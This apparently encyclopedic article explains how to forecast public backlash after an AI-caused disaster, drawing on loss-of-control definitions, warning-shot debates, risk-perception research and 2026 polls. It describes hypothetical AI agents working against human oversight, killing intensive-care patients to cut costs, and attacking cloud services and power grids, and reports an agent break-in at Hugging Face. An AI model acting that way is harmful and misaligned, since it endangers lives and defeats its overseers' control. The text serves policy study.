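# Public backlash and anti-AI movements after an AI-caused disaster

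## The reaction to be forecast and the evidence available

A backlash against a technology is a hostile public reaction, expressed in opinion polls, demands for restriction, protests, votes, and hostility toward the people who make the technology. Nuclear power faced a backlash after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and genetically modified food faced one in Europe in the late 1990s. Artificial intelligence (AI) already has critics and protest groups, but by December 2026 no AI system had carried out an attack that killed large numbers of people, so any forecast of the public reaction to such an attack has to rely on indirect evidence.

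### What counts as the disaster

An AI-caused disaster is an event in which the actions of an AI system cause deaths or large-scale damage, including a failed attempt by AI to seize control. The forecast covers only attacks that fail or that people contain, after which elections, courts and news media still work, because a backlash requires people who can answer pollsters, protest, sue and vote.

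Most scenarios of this kind involve an AI agent. An agent receives a goal and takes many steps toward it, such as writing files, running programs, using websites and handing parts of the job to other agents, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines an agent partly by these abilities and partly by its pursuit of goals "with little to no human oversight".

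Loss of control is the other term that needs care, because definitions differ on whether humans can get control back. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise refers to "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader definition that doesn't require the loss to be permanent. It covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

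The broader definition is more useful for forecasting public reaction, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) has a fitting category, "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. The playbook sorts scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Bounded cases fall between "deviation", which covers harm that people contain fairly easily, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. An AI system that shut down the electricity grids of several countries for a week before engineers regained control would be a bounded case.

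Some losses of control would never produce a disaster in this sense. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish active loss, in which a system works against human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer supervise them. A passive loss doesn't happen on a particular date. Any resentment it causes would build slowly, so the methods for forecasting a response to a shock don't apply to it.

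Misuse cases are harder to classify. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, there is a human to blame, and it's a judgment call whether "the actions of an AI system" caused the deaths. A forecaster should state that judgment at the start, since the public will be arguing over the same question.

A backlash forecast takes the disaster as given and estimates what people would do next, so the likelihood of the disaster can stay open. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of capabilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". They were grading the quality of the evidence, not estimating a probability, and their review covers systems available up to mid-2025.

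### Six outcomes that people run together

"There would be a huge backlash" is not yet a forecast, because it could refer to any of six things:

- Opinion: what people say about the risks and benefits of AI, and how far they trust the companies that build it.
- Demands for restriction: support for particular measures, from compulsory safety audits to a moratorium (a temporary halt, by law or in practice) or an outright ban.
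- Protest: marches, blockades, boycotts and other action that costs the participants time or money.
- Hostility toward people: harassment, threats or violence against those who run AI companies or work for them.
- Votes: whether AI changes how people vote, and whether candidates campaign on it.
- Persistence: how long each of the other five lasts.

Public worry about AI and support for banning it can diverge even without a disaster. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported a poll in which Americans were worried that AI would take jobs and wanted its development to slow down but not stop. Anyone who had inferred support for a ban from that worry would have been wrong.

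Much of the gap between opinion and votes comes from salience, which is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. A voter may favor strict limits on AI and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. A disaster could make AI much more salient while barely changing people's opinions of it, particularly where most people already distrusted AI companies. A poll that measured only whether people think AI is dangerous would miss the rise in salience.

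### Focusing events and the dispute over warning shots

Political scientists call a disaster that pushes an issue up the agenda a focusing event. Such an event is sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Officials and companies therefore have no time to settle on an account of what happened before the public finds out. The event gives a hearing to groups that already wanted change and forces supporters of the status quo to defend it in public.

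The political scientist John Kingdon argued that attention alone is not enough to change policy. Major change becomes possible when people recognize a problem, a workable solution is ready, and the political mood favors acting, all at the same time. After Chernobyl, fallout over much of Europe made the problem undeniable, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had staff who could draft treaties. Governments adopted two conventions, on early notification and on assistance, within about five months. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top rating on the international severity scale, but the international response was a non-binding action plan.

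People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident serious enough to alert people to greater danger but not so large that recovery is impossible. Many of them expect one to force governments to act. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the head of a leading AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that governments tend to react to events and find it politically hard to justify rules against abstract, low-probability dangers. After an incident, advocates can ask for a response to a failure that everyone has seen. Even then, the post concludes only that pauses and mandatory oversight "may become discussable".

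In the essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster won't persuade the public unless advocates have done their work in advance. She thinks an event persuades only people who already know what it would mean, recognize it quickly and see what to do next. In her hypothetical example, an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of those still listening want to debate end-of-life care.

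Elmore's example is a good one, but the disaster in it is unusually hard to interpret. It barely qualifies as a focusing event, because the public never learns of it all at once. An attack that blacked out a country while the system's operators admitted that they could not stop it would be much less confusing. How far the objection holds seems to depend on the disaster, so it makes sense to describe the disaster in detail before estimating anything else.

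In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would succeed in killing everyone, so any disaster that people survive will come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then say that the remedy is a smarter AI, or a faster push toward AI that defends against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a precedent, since even the possibility that a laboratory leak had caused millions of deaths did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. But they also point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. A disaster can therefore lead to a drastic response even when the two are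 only weakly linked, and a lot depends on who has a demand ready.

Both objections are mainly about whether the public would draw the right lesson. A forecaster needs to estimate whether people would react at all and how strongly, and people can be furious about something they have misunderstood. A commenter on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug. Forecasting "the reaction to a warning shot" therefore assumes that people will take the event as a warning, which is part of what the forecaster should be estimating. It is safer to specify the deaths, damage, cause and visibility of the event, and then estimate how people would interpret it.

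There is a little evidence on how much a disaster would change skeptics' minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a forecasting study that asked AI-risk skeptics about an escalating series of incidents that ended with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The skeptics expected to raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.10% to only 0.25%. This supports the view that prior beliefs govern the response, at least among people with considered opinions. But the skeptics were calm when they predicted how their beliefs would change, and the question concerned a danger far larger than the incidents themselves. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.25% could still want the company responsible shut down immediately.

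Others in the debate think that political will to restrict AI could form without a disaster. They argued in 2026 that concern about AI had been rising for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of that year, and that job losses might create the will for restriction without any attack. They also argued that the comparison with industrial accidents is misleading, because politicians could usually wait for such an accident without risking their own lives. An AI system that escaped control could kill politicians along with everyone else. In their view, politicians who understood this would treat it like the threat of war, just as governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

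The reply is that most people change their beliefs after a vivid experience rather than by working out where their interests lie. They learn poorly from history and worse from abstract prediction. On this view, a fictional experience might also change their minds, such as a film or a detailed scenario. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because those early decisions involved a few officials with secret briefings, and mass opinion had little influence.

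Polls taken before and after a disaster could partly settle these disagreements. If a disaster persuades people by itself, opinion should jump among the indifferent as well as the worried. If the effect depends on preparation, most of the change should come from people who had already heard the case against AI. If concern rises steadily before any disaster, the eventual jump may be small because fewer people remain to be persuaded, so a modest shift in the polls could accompany a very strong backlash.

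### What each kind of evidence can show

No available evidence comes from a real mass-casualty disaster caused by AI. Each kind of evidence in the table lacks either a real disaster of that scale or AI as the cause, and some lack both.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past disasters with other technologies | How real publics, parties and companies behaved over months and years, including protest and votes | Whether people would treat AI like a reactor, a chemical plant or an oil rig |
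| Surveys from just before and just after a disaster | The size of the first shift in opinion | How much of the shift comes from the event and how much from the coverage and politics around it |
| Experiments on machine failure | Whether people judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same harm | How they would react amid real deaths and weeks of news |
| Polls about AI | The state of opinion before a disaster, and how it differs between groups | How far a shock would move it |
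| AI incidents so far | Whether news of a failure reaches people, and how companies explain it | The response to mass deaths |
| Expert forecasts | What informed people expect and where they disagree | Whether they are right, since nobody has a record of predicting this kind of event |

Past disasters are the best evidence about protest, votes and how long a reaction lasts, because no experiment can produce those. They are also easy to misread. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the release of radiation was negligible and nobody died at the time, yet about 140,000 people left their homes. Utilities canceled many planned reactors in the years that followed, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012. The accident was only one of several causes of this reaction. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier, officials contradicted one another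 in public, and utilities had already been canceling orders because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity. A forecaster who expects an AI disaster to produce the same sequence of events will probably overestimate the reaction.

The choice of cases adds to the error, because an average over famous disasters overstates the usual response. Writers on backlash return to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island because a backlash followed, while disasters that changed little attract fewer studies. Forecasters can avoid this by selecting cases based on the features of the event, before looking at how the public reacted.

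Experiments can separate causes that occur together in real events. Researchers randomly assign people to read that either a machine or a human caused the same accident, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from that detail. But participants are judging a paragraph minutes after reading it, without seeing politicians or grieving relatives on television, so the results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Real incidents don't have this artificial setting, but those involving AI have been small so far. Even the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, killed nobody.

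### The order of the work

A forecaster first establishes how many people died, what the AI system did, how soon the cause became clear, and whether the danger seems to be over. The forecaster then needs a baseline of public opinion before the event, preferably from polls taken at the time, because people who are asked afterward tend to misremember what they used to think. The next step is to estimate how far opinion will first move from that baseline in the weeks after the event, adjusting for whether blame spreads from one system to AI in general and whether a dispute over the cause divides people by party.

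After estimating the change in opinion, the forecaster turns to demands for bans, protests, hostility toward AI workers and votes, which all require more than a change of mind. Demands for a ban require a proposal that people can support, a march requires organizers, hostility requires a target within reach, and an electoral effect requires candidates who differ on AI. The forecaster also has to consider how much people depend on AI at work and in daily life, since that limits what they would be willing to give up. The last step is to estimate separately how quickly each outcome will fade, because poll answers may drift back within months, while a law passed in the first weeks stays in force until repealed.

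## Which features of a disaster make people afraid

A disaster's death toll is a poor guide to how frightened people will be, yet forecasters often give only that number. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) points out that preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people would avoid a hospital for that reason. By contrast, millions of Americans cut back on flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed about 3,000 people.

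Some risk analysts measured the social impact of an accident that kills N people as N^α, with α greater than 1, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. If α is 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people has an impact of 1,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a combined impact of 100. The 1984 paper *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* rejected every formula of this kind, partly because people also treat an accident as a sign of trouble to come, and accidents with the same number of deaths can differ greatly in how much trouble they seem to signal.

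### The psychometric method

The psychometric paradigm is a method for explaining perceived risk by having people rate many hazards on the same set of scales. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used it to study 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged how risky each item was overall and rated it on nine seven-point scales. Four scales covered whether the risk kills many people at once, whether it is usually fatal, whether death is immediate, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread. The other five covered whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is, and how well scientists and the people exposed understand it.

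Many of these ratings are correlated. Hazards that people consider uncontrollable, for example, also tend to strike them as catastrophic and dreadful. Psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for these correlations. Two dimensions, called dread risk and unknown risk, were enough. A hazard high in dread risk feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people without their consent. A hazard high in unknown risk is new and causes harm after a delay, and neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it well.

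Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Two dimensions, very similar to those in the original study, accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine ratings, and the ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years. Nuclear power averaged 5.28 on the dread scale and motor vehicles 2.56. Participants also judged nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles, although cars kill and injure far more people.

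In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk. This is the most useful claim about these dimensions for forecasting backlash.

That claim has held up less well than the two dimensions. In 1978, the hazards people thought riskiest were also the ones they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest hazard on the list, yet on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. The 2013 answers look noisy, since the same people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. An average close to "no change" for handguns could also hide sharp disagreement. Even so, it seems safest to use dread to predict fear and to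 estimate support for restrictions separately.

Unfamiliarity predicts fear even less reliably. In the 2013 data, people saw hazards high in unknown risk as less risky than hazards they understood well, and this effect was about as large as the opposite effect of dread. Many of the hazards were familiar ones, such as smoking and police work, so the finding is weak evidence about a technology as new as AI. But it is a reason not to assume that people will fear an AI system just because nobody can explain how it works.

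### Accidents as signals

The Three Mile Island accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power, even though Slovic expected it to cause few if any later cancer deaths. He attributed this reaction to the accident's signal value, which is how far people take an accident as a sign of worse to come, apart from the harm it did. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends because people already know how trains crash, whereas a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory suggests that the people in charge do not understand the technology they are running.

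Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, built signal value into a wider account of how a minor event can have major consequences. News of the event passes through scientists, journalists, campaign groups, government agencies and circles of friends. Each of them drops some of the information, emphasizes other parts and adds an interpretation, so the danger can seem larger or smaller by the time it reaches most people. Kasperson and colleagues named four features of the information that can strengthen the reaction:

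- Volume: heavy coverage revives old fears and crowds out other subjects, even if the reporting is balanced.
- Dispute: when experts contradict each other in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard.
- Drama: during the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.
- Symbols: a phrase or image can carry associations of its own, as the mushroom cloud does for nuclear energy.

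The effects can then spread from the victims to the company, its industry and other technologies. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. French producers had expected to gain customers from the recall.

Officials' statements can also act as signals. If regulators say that a water contaminant is less dangerous than other everyday risks, people may conclude that the regulators do not care about those who will be harmed. People might draw the same conclusion about an AI company that responded to a fatal accident by pointing out how many lives its products save.

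Kasperson and colleagues offered this as a framework for research and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. Their caution seems right, because the framework allows for a risk to be amplified or, like radon gas in houses, to worry few people, so it can fit almost any outcome after the fact. A forecaster can use it as a checklist of things that could raise or lower an estimate, but needs another source for the estimate itself.

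### What people did after September 11

People can report dread on a questionnaire without acting on it. Gigerenzer tried to measure dread by its effect on behavior. He hypothesized that some Americans who were afraid to fly after September 11 drove instead, and that some of them died on the road because driving is more dangerous.

After the September 11 attacks, passengers flew 20%, 17% and 12% fewer miles in October, November and December 2001 than in the same months of 2000. Before the attacks, miles driven were up 0.9% from the previous year. They were up 2.8% in the last three months of 2001, and the increase stayed near 3% until September 2002, then dropped to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, miles driven rose 5.2% in the first three months after the attacks.

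To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer averaged the number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine to each average, because 2001 had been slightly worse than average even before the attacks. In the 12 months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. Gigerenzer stressed that the figure was an estimate, because a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

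Other psychologists reanalyzed the first three months and disagreed, as *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) recounts. These critics pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so growth of nearly 3% after the attacks was ordinary. They found a significant rise in traffic deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. They argued that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse.

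Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* (2012) with figures for each state. Monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles after the attacks, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Traffic deaths rose most in the states where driving increased most. Distance from New York City explained some of the extra driving, but the number of highways and registered cars in a state explained more, which is evidence against stress as the main cause.

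*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a comment on Gigerenzer's first paper on the subject, raised the possibility of an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what individuals did from totals for a whole group. This further objection applies even to the state figures, because nobody has a record of which drivers had given up a flight.

Attacks in Europe had different secondary effects. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. After the 2005 bombings of London's public transport, Ayton and colleagues found that Underground journeys were 7.1% below the number they expected and bicycle journeys were 10.6% above it. Cyclists suffered 214 more casualties than expected over six months, a rise of 15.4%, while car casualties did not increase.

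In all three countries, people avoided the kind of transport that had been attacked, so that part of the finding looks solid. The estimate of 1,595 deaths is much less certain, and it would be a mistake to use it as a multiplier for other disasters. What people did instead depended on the alternatives they had, and an AI disaster might leave them with few. People frightened by an attack on the electricity grid, for example, could hardly stop using electricity, though they could stop using chatbots.

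### Sjöberg's criticism

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric paradigm looks more successful than it is because researchers average people's risk ratings before analyzing them, which removes most of the disagreement between people. Suppose that differences between hazards contribute 1 unit of variance to the ratings and personal differences contribute 4. A model that predicts the hazard differences perfectly will explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual answers. If the researchers first average the answers of 75 people, the personal part shrinks to 4/75, and the same model explains 1/(1 + 4/75), or about 95%. The higher figure doesn't mean that the model better explains why one person is terrified of nuclear power and a neighbor is not. Sjöberg estimated that the method explains around a fifth of the variance among individuals. He also suspected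 that people dread a hazard partly because they judge it risky, which would make dread a poor explanation of that judgment.

The largest data set of this kind is the Basel Risk Norms, which contain average ratings of 1,004 hazards. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected them in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* and found that the nine scales explained 81.8% of the variance in perceived risk. They tested the predictions on hazards they had held back when fitting the model, so overfitting does not explain the result. One group of people rated the overall risk and another rated the nine features, so a single person's mood could not have produced the correlation. These checks do not answer the complaint about averages, and Hussain and colleagues listed the lack of individual results among their limitations. Fox-Glassman and Weber also conceded the point, but defended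 averages as a way to get a broad view of many hazards at once.

The criticism matters less for forecasting national poll results than for forecasting marches and threats. A poll result is itself an average, so a method that predicts averages well is suited to it. Marches and threats come from small minorities, and the average level of dread predicts them poorly.

The Basel data also cast doubt on the neat division into dread and unknown risk. Across 1,004 hazards, one dimension that resembled dread explained much more than any other. The second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness was at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words people associate with each hazard, the explained variance rose to 91.0%. The nine questions evidently miss something, part of which Hussain and colleagues traced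 to emotion and to how familiar a hazard is.

### Where AI falls on the scales

Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 hazards in the Basel Risk Norms. But participants finished their ratings on October 10, 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT, when far fewer people had any direct experience of AI, so the ratings don't show how people in late 2026 would rate it. Participants also rated only single words or two-word phrases, so "artificial intelligence" covers everything from a spelling checker to an autonomous weapon.

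There is somewhat closer evidence on cyberattacks. In *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues had people rate online hazards such as viruses and identity theft on similar scales. Severity, catastrophic potential and dread all helped predict how risky people thought these hazards were, which suggests the scales also work for digital harm. These were all attacks by people, though, and an attack that no human ordered might feel less controllable.

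A forecaster would do better to ask a new sample of the public the nine questions about AI and about the particular disaster. A few hundred responses would be enough for stable averages. If there is no time for a survey, the forecaster has to guess the ratings, and it helps to have people who do not work in AI guess independently as well.

### Two AI disasters on the same scales

Suppose AI agents cause two disasters. In the first, they break into a cloud computing company, steal customer data and take services offline for two days before engineers stop them, but nobody dies. In the second, they shut down a regional electricity grid for five days in winter, and 400 people die.

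The table gives guesses for both, alongside the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber found for nuclear power and motor vehicles. It reverses two of their scales, control and newness, so that a higher number always means a more dreaded or less known risk.

| Feature (rated 1 to 7) | Contained cyberattack (guess) | Lethal grid attack (guess) | Nuclear power (2013) | Motor vehicles (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
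| Involuntary | 5 | 7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Uncontrollable | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Kills many at once | 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Causes dread | 3 | 6 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Fatal | 1 | 5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| **Average of the dread scales** | **3.0** | **6.2** | **5.6** | **3.6** |
| Delayed harm | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Unknown to science | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| New | 6 | 7 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
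| **Average of the unknown scales** | **5.3** | **5.0** | **3.7** | **2.2** |

The two attacks score almost the same on the unknown scales but very differently on dread. The grid attack scores above nuclear power, the most dreaded item on the 2013 list, so a forecaster should expect widespread fear and people trying to avoid whatever they hold responsible. The cyberattack scores below motor vehicles on dread and would probably not frighten most people very much. It could still have high signal value, because it involves an unfamiliar system that its makers failed to control. Regulators, insurers and people who already follow AI would react to that first, and concern would spread further if experts argued about the attack in public.

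A forecast based on the death toll would be wrong in both cases. It would predict no reaction to the cyberattack, and the same reaction to the grid attack as to about four days of deaths on American roads, at the rate in Gigerenzer's data.

The comparison with nuclear power and cars is rough, because the 2013 participants rated whole technologies and the guesses are for single events. The guesses also depend on the details. If the agents in the cyberattack had also gained control of intensive-care equipment in several hospitals, and engineers had shut the agents down an hour before patients would have died, the death toll would still be zero. But the ratings for killing many at once, dread and fatality might rise to 5, 5 and 4, which would raise the dread average from 3.0 to 4.8. People at Three Mile Island reacted to that sort of danger, an explosion that never happened. The description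 of a disaster should therefore include what people will believe nearly happened.

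## What people think of AI before any disaster

About 55% of Americans already had a negative view of AI in 2026, so a forecaster who predicts that a disaster would turn 55% against it is predicting almost no change. The second step is therefore to establish the baseline, which takes more than looking up one number because polls on AI give very different results.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data and found that more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one in all five. The negative share ranged from 39% to 57% and the positive share from 9% to 42%, and much of that spread seems to come from how the pollsters asked the question.

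### Choosing a survey

Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers. The other four pollsters surveyed standing panels recruited at random, mostly by mail. Opt-in panels can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% did.

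Opt-in polls can still be useful for tracking change, because a constant bias cancels out when a forecaster subtracts one result from another. But the bias may change after a disaster, because people who are furious about AI might become more willing to join a survey about it.

Poll results may also depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a May survey in which people could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. 52% did so, while 39% saw more harm and 9% saw more good. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered only harm or good, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about people's day-to-day lives, so the middle answer probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But it does seem to attract mild optimists more than mild pessimists, since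 pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's survey and by 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

A forecast that opinion will move by ten points is incomplete unless it names the poll question. Someone who is mildly worried about AI might give Gallup the middle answer today and switch to "more harm" after a disaster. The same person may already be telling Quinnipiac that AI does more harm than good, and so wouldn't add to the shift in that poll.

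Even within a single survey, answers depend on the exact wording of the question. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% bad. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while opinion on health care was almost evenly split. Pollsters also change their wording over the years. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so comparisons with that year are a little less certain.

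Poll results on the pace of AI development can depend heavily on which answers are offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll with two choices, in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% said "too fast" in a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Quinnipiac offered four options in September, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. All three results could be summarized as "Americans want caution on AI", but only Quinnipiac's gives any idea of how many people would halt development.

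Knowing who paid for a poll also helps in interpreting it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause. That is about twice the share who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll a year later, probably in part because Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another campaign group, as saying that 81% of voters in the group's own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. The high figure is unsurprising, since few voters are likely to ask for candidates who oppose safety.

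Sponsored polls can have some value. AIPI (2026), an advocacy group that surveys voters about AI, presented the case against early regulation as well as the case for it. But an advocacy group chooses which questions to ask and which results to publicize, so a forecaster should use its figures only after reading the full questionnaire, and preferably alongside an independent poll on the same point.

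### American opinion in 2026

The table gives the general questions asked by Roser's five pollsters and by AP-NORC. For Quinnipiac, it uses the September poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), instead of the March poll in Roser's comparison. The question about AI's effect on the country comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the one about concern and excitement comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

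| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 4–11 | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | 1,202 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | not offered | 34% |
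| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Developing too fast or too slowly | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

A single poll shows the level of opinion but not its direction. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then climbed back to 39%. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, or a point a month. At that rate, a poll taken six months later would have shown a six-point rise without any disaster, but the trend did not continue, so extrapolating it would also have been wrong. Forecasters can instead use the most recent poll and allow for a few points of drift in either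 direction.

The national figure also doesn't show the rise in concern among young adults. Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 39% two years earlier. Over the same period, the share fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 and stayed at 59% among those 65 and over.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser reads the combined 73% as the share who believe that the risk exists, which is generous because people can call themselves somewhat concerned about almost anything. In the ABC poll two weeks later, 33% rated the risk of human extinction from AI as high. The share of Americans who firmly believe in the risk is probably closer to a third than to three-quarters.

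Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans (52%) than agents (33%). The question forced a choice, so the 33% doesn't measure how many people fear autonomous agents. CBS News found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Still, if agents did cause a disaster, many people might first ask who had ordered it.

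AI companies would be an obvious target. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to do. Large majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine (71%) and make tasks easier (68%), but even more thought they wanted to replace human workers (78%) and gain more power for themselves (78%). Many respondents evidently believed that the companies were trying to do something useful and also seeking power.

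Support for some AI safeguards is already too high to rise much. Ninety-one percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A disaster could add at most 14 points to the second figure, so a forecaster who tracked only that question might conclude that people had hardly reacted. The share who wanted to stop development until safety can be evaluated was 30%, which could more than triple, and the 47% who preferred slowing down are the most likely to join them. Support for stopping is therefore a much better measure of demands for restriction, although it refers to a conditional halt and not a permanent ban.

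### Opinion in other countries

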